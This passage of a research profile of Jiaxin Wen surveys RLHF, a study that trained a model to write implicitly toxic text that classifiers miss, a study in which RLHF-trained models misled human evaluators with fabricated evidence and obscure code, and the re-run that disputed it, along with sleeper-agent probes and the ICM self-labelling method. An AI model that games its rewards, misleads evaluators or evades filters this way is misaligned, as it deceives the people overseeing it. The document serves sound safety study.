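# Jiaxin Wen on RLHF that misleads human evaluators and on training without human labels

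## Jiaxin Wen's path into alignment research and the first studies

Jiaxin Wen is a PhD candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, and a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want from them. Most of Wen's work in the field is about how to train a language model on tasks that people cannot judge reliably. An expert may spend hours checking a long program or a research result and still miss a mistake. Wen's 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is about what models learn when fallible people grade their output. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) proposed letting a model label its own training data instead. Two earlier studies, from Wen's years as a master's student in Beijing, led up to these papers. One tested automatic filters, and the other tested people who had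 help.

### How human feedback trains a model

Developers start from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It has learned a great deal from this training, but it continues text rather than answering questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it on example answers and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

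It begins with ratings. In the usual form, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, an annotator reads a query with two answers from the model and picks the better one. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers next train a reward model to imitate the annotators. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a query $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$:

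$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this step with a penalty that grows as the model moves further from its starting point.

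The penalty exists because the reward model only imitates human judgement, and a language model in training can find answers that the reward model scores too highly. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, define it as "exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of what the user actually wants". For instance, if annotators tend to prefer long answers, a model can gain reward by padding. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a pattern that several groups have observed, in which the expected reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls.

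A developer who watches only the reward will not notice this. Noticing it requires golden labels, which are the answers researchers treat as correct when they score a model or a human evaluator. These labels can come from an answer key, tests a program must pass, or careful annotators. If the labels are wrong, the score will be wrong too.

Both safeguards weaken on tasks that people judge badly. The ratings contain mistakes, the reward model learns them, and there may be no golden labels to expose them. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of models that produce millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse. In comments on an online forum, Wen has insisted on distinguishing this problem from elicitation, which means getting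 a model to use abilities it already has.

### From Tsinghua to Berkeley

Wen studied computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as an undergraduate from 2017 and a master's student from 2022, in the CoAI research group under Minlie Huang. Much of the early work was on chatbots. On a homepage from the master's years, Wen lists several large Chinese dialogue models, mentions work with Huang and with Hongning Wang, and states the goal of a research career in "superalignment", the alignment of systems more capable than people. Wen already asks there whether one could create training data "without human involvement", though the idea then was to ground the data in the physical world or in symbolic engines.

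Wen moved into alignment proper in 2024. A CV that Wen posted in early 2025 lists an internship with New York University's Alignment Research Group from April 2024, the MATS programme from June and contract research for the AI company Anthropic from August. MATS pairs junior researchers with established ones for a period of research in Berkeley. Wen's profile page on the MATS website lists Akbir Khan, Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris as mentors, and the topics as deception that arises unintentionally from RLHF and the safe use of models that developers do not trust. The page now describes Wen as a PhD candidate at Berkeley. Wen's later work includes *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), on forecasting which of two research ideas will do better in experiments, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents do alignment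 research.

The dblp page *Jiaxin Wen* mixes Wen's alignment papers with papers by namesakes on video streaming, quantum optics and terrain mapping, none of which appear on Wen's own CV.

### Toxic text that filters miss

Companies use toxicity classifiers, programs that flag abusive or hateful text, to screen what chatbots produce. Implicit toxicity is harmful meaning expressed without openly offensive words. It can use sarcasm, euphemism or metaphor, and recognising it often takes some knowledge of the world. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models could write implicitly toxic text that these classifiers would miss.

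They began by instructing GPT-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, to respond in this way to provocative queries. Three annotators, all students of English, then marked each response as toxic or not, and the researchers treated their judgments as the correct labels. Each of five classifiers passed as harmless between 58.47% and 96.69% of the responses that the annotators marked as toxic. Davinci003, a language model that the researchers prompted to act as a classifier, had the lowest miss rate, but on four older collections of toxic text it had never missed more than 26.25%. The contrast is weaker for Google's Perspective API, which already missed between 72% and 77% of the toxic text in three of those four collections.

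The researchers then used RLHF to make a model more toxic, the opposite of its usual purpose. They trained LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, on GPT-3.5-turbo's responses, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that gave higher scores to implicit toxicity than to either open abuse or harmless text. The reward also penalized responses caught by one of the five classifiers, which the team had built from a dataset called BAD. GPT-3.5-turbo supplied the ratings in place of people. The table gives the miss rates before and after the reinforcement learning.

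| Classifier | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (Google) | 97.03% | 99.55% |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | 94.64% | 97.81% |
| Classifier trained on the ToxiGen dataset | 69.05% | 82.51% |
| Classifier trained on the BAD dataset | 64.29% | 90.16% |
| Davinci003 | 58.34% | 62.85% |

The jump is largest for the BAD classifier, as expected, since the model was trained directly against it. The other four rows are more informative because those classifiers played no part in the reward and still missed more, though only the ToxiGen one got much worse. The share of responses that annotators marked as toxic rose only slightly, from 54.02% to 58.84%, so the training mostly made the toxicity harder to detect. When the researchers kept the penalty but dropped the learned reward model, the toxic share fell to 20.90%, since the easiest way to get past a filter is to write something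 harmless.

The team also tried to improve detection by training a new classifier on the BAD data plus 4,000 toxic responses that people had labelled, half from each model. It caught 78.69% of the toxic responses from the reinforcement-trained model, compared with 9.84% for the old BAD classifier and 37.16% for Davinci003, and it did slightly better than before on the BAD data itself. Most of that gain did not depend on training with the reinforcement-trained model's responses, since a version trained only on GPT-3.5-turbo's responses and the BAD data still caught 71.58%. The paper does not include a second round in which a fresh model is trained against the new classifier, so the improvement holds for known sources of toxic text but perhaps not for an adversary who adapts.

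The experiment provides useful but narrow evidence about oversight. The researchers induced the behaviour on purpose, so the results show what filters can miss under deliberate attack but leave open whether ordinary training would produce it. The measurement also uses human annotators as the standard, which assumes that people can see the toxicity that the software overlooks.

The classifiers of 2023 are out of date, but newer models share the weakness. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4o frequently misread metaphorical hate speech, and the specialised safety models ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard often classified it as harmless. *ShieldVLM* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in detecting harmful combinations of pictures and text. There too, a detector built for the purpose did best, ahead of much larger general models.

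### Helping people repair programs

Unlike the first study, the second does not assume that people can see what is wrong. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose contest problems that were hard for both GPT-4 and most programmers. GPT-4 wrote a program that failed some of its tests, and a person had to fix it. The help was a decomposition, meaning the same program split into smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask. An automatic check compared the two versions' outputs on the tests to make sure the decomposition had not corrected the program.

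Some ways of cutting up a program help and others get in the way. The paper therefore defines the *assistive value* of a decomposition by what happens when somebody works with it:

$$\eta(A_d) = \int_0^T \mathrm{eval}(A_d^t)\,dt$$

Here $A_d$ is the decomposed program, $A_d^t$ is the program after a person has spent time $t$ repairing it, and eval is the share of tests the program passes. The value is the area under the curve of that share over time, so it is higher when the person fixes more of the program and fixes it earlier. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at the start of a 30-minute session. If the person fixes it completely at minute 10, the value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24, compared with 0.4 × 25 + 1 × 5 = 15 if they fix it at minute 25.

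To learn what makes the value high, the researchers had annotators repair several decompositions and write down what had helped or hindered them. The researchers then put five pairs of better and worse decompositions, with these comments, into GPT-4's prompts as examples. Without any retraining, GPT-4 criticised a decomposition, rewrote it in light of the criticism, and picked the most promising result.

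The participants were 30 Python programmers, mainly college students, who worked a total of 177 hours. Eleven counted as experts, including six medallists in national or international informatics olympiads. The other 19 could handle medium-level practice problems but rarely hard ones. On 30 test problems, the learned decompositions more than doubled the share of programs that non-experts repaired completely, from 30.0% to 63.3%. The abstract's "33.3% more problems" refers to this increase in percentage points. The experts' share rose from 56.7% to 90%. Non-experts became 3.3 times faster, needing 12 minutes instead of 40 to get the programs to pass an average of 68% of tests, and experts became 2.4 times faster. Non-experts with help did about as well as experts without it. Nearly all the benefit came on the hard problems.

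Wen and colleagues also asked programmers to look at two decompositions, without repairing anything, and say which would help more. They were right 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance. GPT-4, given examples from real repair sessions, was right 78.1% of the time. This smaller result matters more for the rest of Wen's work than the headline result, because RLHF usually relies on the same kind of quick preference between two outputs. Here, the programmers' preferences didn't predict which decomposition would help them.

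The decompositions also helped AI judges, though accuracy remained low. On one of the two problem sets, they raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy in judging whether GPT-4's programs were correct from 6.1% to 22.4%. GPT-4 scored 10.2% when it judged its own programs unaided.

It is unclear how far the human results carry over to real supervision. The comparison itself is fair, since it used the same problems with and without help, and the gains were too large to put down to chance. But every program in the test was faulty, and participants were told to debug it. They could also submit their code to an online judge as they worked and stop once it passed all the hidden tests. The experiment therefore measured how well people repair an answer they know is wrong when they have a reliable signal that they are done. A person supervising a model on a hard task has no such signal and must first decide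 whether anything is wrong. The paper acknowledges part of this limitation, noting that it did not test decomposition on programs with subtle errors of the kind people tend to overlook.

Later evidence suggests that noticing is the harder part. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 attempts by people to check coding agents' work that contained silent defects. In 31 attempts, participants never evaluated the risks raised by the task's requirements. They resolved 28 of the defects, only two of them by reading and editing the code by hand. In some cases, the defect remained even though participants had evidence in front of them that revealed it.

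## The experiment with human evaluators and the re-run that disputed it

People in the code-repair study knew that the program was wrong, but in the next experiment they had to work out for themselves whether a model's outputs were correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF. The training barely improved the outputs, but people approved more of them. In 2026 three other researchers published a partial re-run and attributed much of this result to how the training was set up.

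### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores an output can receive. The first, $R^*$, is true correctness, which generally only experts with unlimited time could establish. The second, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of an ordinary evaluator with limited time, who takes shortcuts and misses subtle errors. The third, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the automatic score, usually from a reward model, that developers use in place of human verdicts during training.

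Ordinary reward hacking raises $R^{\text{train}}$ without raising $R^*$. Wen and colleagues hypothesise that it will often raise $R^{\text{human}}$ as well. If people fall for confident rhetoric, a reward model trained on their ratings will favour it too, and a model that learns to exploit the reward model will also fool people. This does more harm than exploiting the reward model alone, since people can reject a bad output only if they notice that it is bad. Fooling people is also harder for a model to learn, because training never exposes it to $R^{\text{human}}$ directly.

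Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry, or U-Sophistry, meaning that a model gets better at convincing people of wrong answers although its developers did not intend it to. Earlier researchers had mostly studied intended sophistry (I-Sophistry), which they induced on purpose by telling a model to deceive, training it on malicious code, or using rewards designed to be hacked. Wen and colleagues said they had instead used a standard RLHF pipeline, and the later dispute is mainly about that claim.

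### The design

The experiment used two tasks for which $R^*$ was already known. QuALITY is a set of reading-comprehension questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers kept two answer choices per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average.

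The models were Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs, both small even then. After some training on example answers, each went through reinforcement learning with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF. There were three set-ups, which differed in the reward:

- **QuALITY, task-specific reward.** The reward model learned from ratings that people in an earlier study had given to arguments about QuALITY questions.
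- **QuALITY, general reward.** The reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- **APPS.** There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The APPS rule came from a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule matched human verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.63 between different people's verdicts and 0.49 between human verdicts and true correctness.

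For the human evaluation, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students experienced in Python. They sampled 250 questions per dataset. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge a QuALITY answer with the full passage on screen, which is far too short to read 5,000 tokens, so they had to skim or search. They had 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. Evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale, and only confidence above 50% counted as approval.

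### What happened to people's judgement

The error rate in the table is the share of outputs that people judged wrongly. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted, $P(R^{\text{human}}=1 \mid R^*=0)$.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
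| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates before and after training cover the same questions, those that the model got wrong both times. Of the 250 questions, the researchers drew 200 in equal numbers from cases where both versions of the model were right and cases where both were wrong, so each false positive rate is based on only about 100 questions.

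Correctness hardly changed in any set-up. On APPS, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, errors rose much more than approvals, so people were also rejecting more of the correct answers. Their final error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random.

The error rate rose for most evaluators (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% on APPS), so a few gullible people could not have caused the overall increase. Tests on these individual changes gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, so the APPS result, which comes from ten evaluators, is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used their full three minutes on QuALITY in both conditions, and on APPS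 they spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues ran a control in which they trained the models on $R^*$ itself and had people judge 160 of the questions. This time correctness improved and the false positive rate rose far less. On QuALITY, evaluators often said they were unsure, because training on this reward had not made the explanations more convincing. The control is good evidence that the flaws in $R^{\text{train}}$ mattered and that reinforcement learning by itself does not mislead people as much.

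### How the models misled people

On QuALITY, the models made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence was more plausible afterwards. In one answer about open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong choice with invented economic statistics, which convinced the evaluator. The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, whereas before training they had often contradicted themselves, sometimes starting with one choice and ending with the other.

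On APPS, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests. In one pair of programs, the initial model's version passed 58.3% of the official tests, but evaluators found the bug because the code was clearly structured. They judged the trained model's version correct, although it passed only 26.8%. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

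### A detector that did not transfer

If people miss these errors, a probe, which is a tool that inspects the model's internal activity, might still catch them. Researchers at Anthropic had built one for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. The probe takes the difference between the model's activations when it affirms and when it denies being a helpful AI, then measures where the activations for a new output fall along that difference. It detected the sleeper agent's flawed programs with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks bad cases above good ones, and 50% is chance.

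Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model. They added a small neural network to strengthen it and searched over many settings, but the best score they reported was about what guessing would give. They concluded that intended sophistry is a poor benchmark for methods meant to detect unintended sophistry.

That conclusion seems right, but it is less clear why the probe failed. A sleeper agent has to represent internally whether its trigger is present, which gives a probe something to detect. A small model that writes a wrong program may have no internal sign that the program is wrong, so the probe's failure doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) nevertheless specifies in advance that a null result in one of its own experiments should be interpreted in light of this one.

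### The re-run

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally wanted to extend the study to AI feedback. They ran the original code on QuALITY with the general reward and reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that each trained model chose a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

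Chandna and colleagues propose that the cause was the code cutting each story to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. Llama 2 could take 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but not this much. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that 86% to 89% of them did not. GPT-4o is a fairly good judge of this, since it answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

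The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. A model trained under these conditions usually cannot work out the right answer, and its reward cannot depend on the facts of the story, so the main thing it can improve is how good its argument sounds.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

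This is a serious problem for the QuALITY results, but the re-run also has gaps. It covered only one of the three set-ups and had no human evaluators. The criticism probably extends to the task-specific reward model, which had the same blind spot, but the team didn't test this. A model that is right 72% of the time also still gives wrong answers, and those could have become more convincing. The re-run has no equivalent of the false positive rate, which measures this.

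The re-run also doesn't isolate the cause. In a further experiment, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new prompts but cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as their explanation predicts, but reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, was still absent. So the missing text explains why the model could not learn to be right, but something about the newer model or the prompts also mattered. One candidate is that the new prompts describe an automatic check that marks which quotations really come from the story, which makes inventing quotations less rewarding. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than Wen and colleagues' hypothesis, which requires approval to rise without an improvement in correctness, so a model stuck near chance could still satisfy the hypothesis.

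The case against the APPS results is weaker. The code for that task limited both the problem description and the model's program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this may have pushed the model towards dense programs that people find hard to read. They put the share of cut-off descriptions at about 35% in their summary and roughly 30% in the detailed section, so most descriptions were complete. They did not retrain a model on this task. In a longer version of the critique on an online forum, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the APPS effect.

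### The reply

The forum version also includes a response that the conference version omits. It comes from the original paper's authors collectively, not from Wen alone. They describe the experiment as a model organism, meaning a model that researchers build to study a particular failure. They say the flaws in the rewards were part of the design and stood in for weak supervision. People with little time cannot check a long article for every answer, they argue, so the reward model did not get the article either. They add that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories can.

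They also defend the word "unintended". They never prompted the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that a hackable reward does not by itself make the resulting behaviour intentional. They write that intentionality is a spectrum and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

This defence is stronger for the reward model than for the model in training. It is realistic to simulate a hurried judge who never opens the article, though the paper says that the people whose ratings trained the task-specific reward had no time limit. It is much harder to think of a developer who would want a model to answer questions about a story while withholding nine tenths of it. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions these choices, which is nearly right. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage,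 but it also omits the passage from the main model's inputs, so most readers would take the omission for shorthand.

The two sides could both be partly right. The models learned to mislead people without anyone asking them to, but under conditions few developers would call standard.

### How others have used the study

Readers had generally taken the set-up as natural. One reader praised the re-run in a 2026 comment on the forum version and pointed out that papers citing the study had not understood it as a model organism. The commenter also noted that the original paper had set itself apart from earlier work because that work used rewards designed to be hacked.

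The study is still a standard citation in research on scalable oversight. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, cite it as showing that RLHF can encourage "convincing but factually flawed outputs". *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites it when discussing models that give misleading descriptions of their work. The study fits that point less well, because its models defended answers and wrote programs, and nobody asked them to report on what they had done.

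The general worry doesn't depend on this one experiment. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. They question how often it happens with paid annotators in an ordinary pipeline. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of responses with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These results show satisfaction and misleading language rising together, but they don't measure whether people came to believe more false things.

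*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal analysis that helps to explain why results differ between set-ups. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and the paper proves that training increases it when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers. If something similar holds for persuasive wrong answers, the effect of RLHF depends on how often the reward favours them, and a reward model that is not given the story will favour them often.

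The debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows that a model can learn to mislead a judge even when no text is missing. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge, and gave the judge the whole problem and the whole written solution. The reward rose while accuracy fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a second player criticised each solution before the judge decided, accuracy peaked about two points higher and stayed there for much longer. Because the judge was a model, the experiment doesn't show how people with complete information would have done.

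## Internal Coherence Maximization: how a model labels its own training data

Wen's 2024 experiment traced misleading answers to the ratings used in training. The next year, Wen and colleagues proposed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that uses no ratings. It starts with a base model and a dataset of unlabelled claims that could each be true or false, such as "this solution to this maths problem is correct" or "answer A is more helpful than answer B". ICM searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. The developer then fine-tunes the same model on those labels, which means training it further on this one task.

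ICM is purely a method of elicitation, because it adds no information about the right answers. It can work only if the base model has already learned roughly what makes a solution correct or an answer harmless.

### The score

ICM scores a labelled dataset $D$ on two properties. The main one is mutual predictability, the sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others:

$$P_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big)$$

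Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label and $\theta$ is the base model. To compute one term, the algorithm puts all the other labelled examples into the model's prompt, adds the input $x_i$, and reads the probability that the model assigns to $y_i$. The logarithm is zero when this probability is 1 and falls as the probability falls. Labels should predict each other well if they all follow one concept the model has learned, such as correctness, but not if they are arbitrary.

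Unfortunately, labelling everything True is also very predictable. After a hundred claims marked True, a language model will expect the next one to be True as well. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty $I(D)$, which counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and the full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot P_\theta(D) - I(D)$$

The developer supplies the rules for what counts as a contradiction. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, gives two of them: different answers to the same problem cannot both be correct, and "A is better than B" rules out "B is better than A". The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50. Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels, without looking at any held-out answers.

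An example from the paper has four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table uses invented probabilities to show the arithmetic, with $\alpha$ set to 50. In this example, the model assigns the same probability to each of the four labels given the other three.

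| Labels, in order | Probability of each label (invented) | 50 × mutual predictability | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The top two rows contain no contradictions, so the consistency rule cannot choose between them. Mutual predictability can, because a model that has learned what "harmless" means will assign lower probability to labels that mark both lying and test-hacking as the harmless option. But the all-True row scores higher than both. Its two contradictory pairs are each counted in both orders, and the resulting penalty of 4 is too small to cancel its lead in predictability. Even with $\alpha$ lowered to 20, the all-True labels would still win, with −8.1 against −8.4. The penalty alone therefore may not rule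 out the degenerate answer, which is why the algorithm also repairs contradictions directly.

### The search

Trying every possible labelling is out of the question, since even 100 true-or-false claims have about $10^{30}$ of them. ICM instead builds up the labels one at a time with a search based on simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution early on so as not to get stuck:

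1. Pick eight examples, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Sample an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the examples labelled so far.
3. If the new label contradicts another one, try the combinations that remove the contradiction and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the result if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by an amount $d$, accept it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ is the current temperature, and otherwise discard it.
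5. Lower the temperature and return to step 2.

The temperature starts at 10 and cannot fall below 0.01. At 10, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 points about 61% of the time. At 1, it accepts the same change less than 1% of the time. Labels can change later in the search, so it can correct early mistakes. In runs with 128 examples, ICM averaged between 2.0 and 3.9 steps per example, depending on the dataset.

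The prompt has to hold all the other labelled examples, which limits ICM to short inputs. For longer inputs, Wen and colleagues wrote a variant that replaces prompting with fine-tuning. It labels the whole dataset with the base model, divides the dataset into parts, trains a copy of the model on all but one part, and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. Where a group of labels contradict each other, the variant keeps the most confident prediction and changes the rest to agree with it. Wen and colleagues used this variant in their largest experiment, which trained a Claude assistant.

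### Results on three benchmarks

In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Wen and colleagues report results on three public datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model had to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it had to judge whether an answer was true. On Alpaca, it had to choose which of two responses to a user was more helpful and harmless. The base model was Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other two datasets. Each training set had 2,048 to 2,560 examples.

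The table gives accuracy on test questions. Alpaca has no answer key, only people's preferences, so the comparison there is with human labels.

| Benchmark | Golden or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

ICM came within about a point of golden labels on the two datasets that have them. Its lead over human labels on Alpaca was about 23 of the 933 test pairs, so it is safer to conclude only that ICM's labels were no worse than people's.

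For the GPT-4o column, Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main commercial models, label each example ten times, and fine-tuned Llama on the majority answers. Although GPT-4o had been trained extensively on human labels, its labels were less useful than those Llama produced for itself. On Alpaca, GPT-4o's labels did about as well as human labels, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data GPT-4o learned from may have limited the quality of its labels.

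*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an older label-free method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS trains a small probe on a model's internal activations to give a statement and its negation confident probabilities that add up to one. Like ICM's repairs, the confidence requirement rules out useless solutions, since a probe that answered 0.5 to everything would be perfectly consistent. Wen and colleagues argue that CCS often finds a feature other than truth because many features pass such a simple consistency test, and that mutual predictability narrows the set.

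The CCS scores come from whichever layer of the network worked best, which favors CCS because a developer without labels could not have known which layer that was. But CCS trains only a small probe and leaves the model unchanged, while the other columns come from fine-tuned models, so some of the gap may be due to fine-tuning.

### Changing one part at a time

Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with a second set that was exactly as accurate but had its errors scattered at random. ICM's labels worked substantially better in every comparison, so they don't work just because base models tolerate a certain number of wrong labels. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to ICM's labels being closer to how the model itself understands the task. If so, ICM's mistakes also follow a pattern, and a model that learns easily from patterned mistakes will tend to repeat them.

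Wen and colleagues also tested how much the algorithm depends on its eight random starting labels. When they started it with eight wrong labels on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately. Random labels led to about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs.

Removing the consistency term made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended by giving every example the same label, as in the last row of the worked example. Wen and colleagues still concluded that mutual predictability was the main reason for ICM's success, because the best runs without the consistency term were often as good as before, although the risk of a collapse was higher.

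### Had the models already seen the answers?

GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca are public, so the web text used to train Llama may include their answers. If Llama memorised them, ICM might only be retrieving them, which would not help on a new task whose answers nobody has written down. Meta has not released Llama's training text, so Wen and colleagues could not check whether it contains the answers, and they offer indirect evidence instead.

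Wen and colleagues argue against memorisation by noting that the Llama models did little better than guessing when asked the questions without any examples (48% on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA). This argument is weak because ICM relies on a base model having abilities that direct questions fail to reveal, and memorised answers could go unnoticed in the same way. Wen and colleagues also turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false judgements, so the models saw a different format from the one online.

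They also argue that Llama, unlike Alibaba's Qwen models, does not have a serious leakage problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence of this contrast on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training with random rewards also raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 but did not help Llama. Wu and colleagues did not run the completion test on GSM8K, TruthfulQA or Alpaca. However, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports high levels of overlap between Llama's training data and the MATH benchmark, though it does not estimate the resulting gain in score.

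The Claude assistant result is the most convincing because memorised labels cannot explain it. The assistant's training examples were private and were not in the base model's training text.

### Simpler methods on the same data

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, investigated which parts of ICM account for its performance. They identified five candidates: showing the model examples with random labels, reusing its predictions as examples (bootstrapping), reusing only its confident predictions, enforcing consistency, and searching for mutual predictability. They then used the first four to build methods that need little compute, and ran them on the datasets that Wen and colleagues had used. Fabien Roger co-wrote both this paper and the revised ICM paper, so the follow-up was not wholly independent.

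For each method, they measured how much it closed the gap between an unaided model and one with golden labels. If a model scores 50% unaided and 70% with golden labels, a method that reaches 65% has closed three quarters of the gap.

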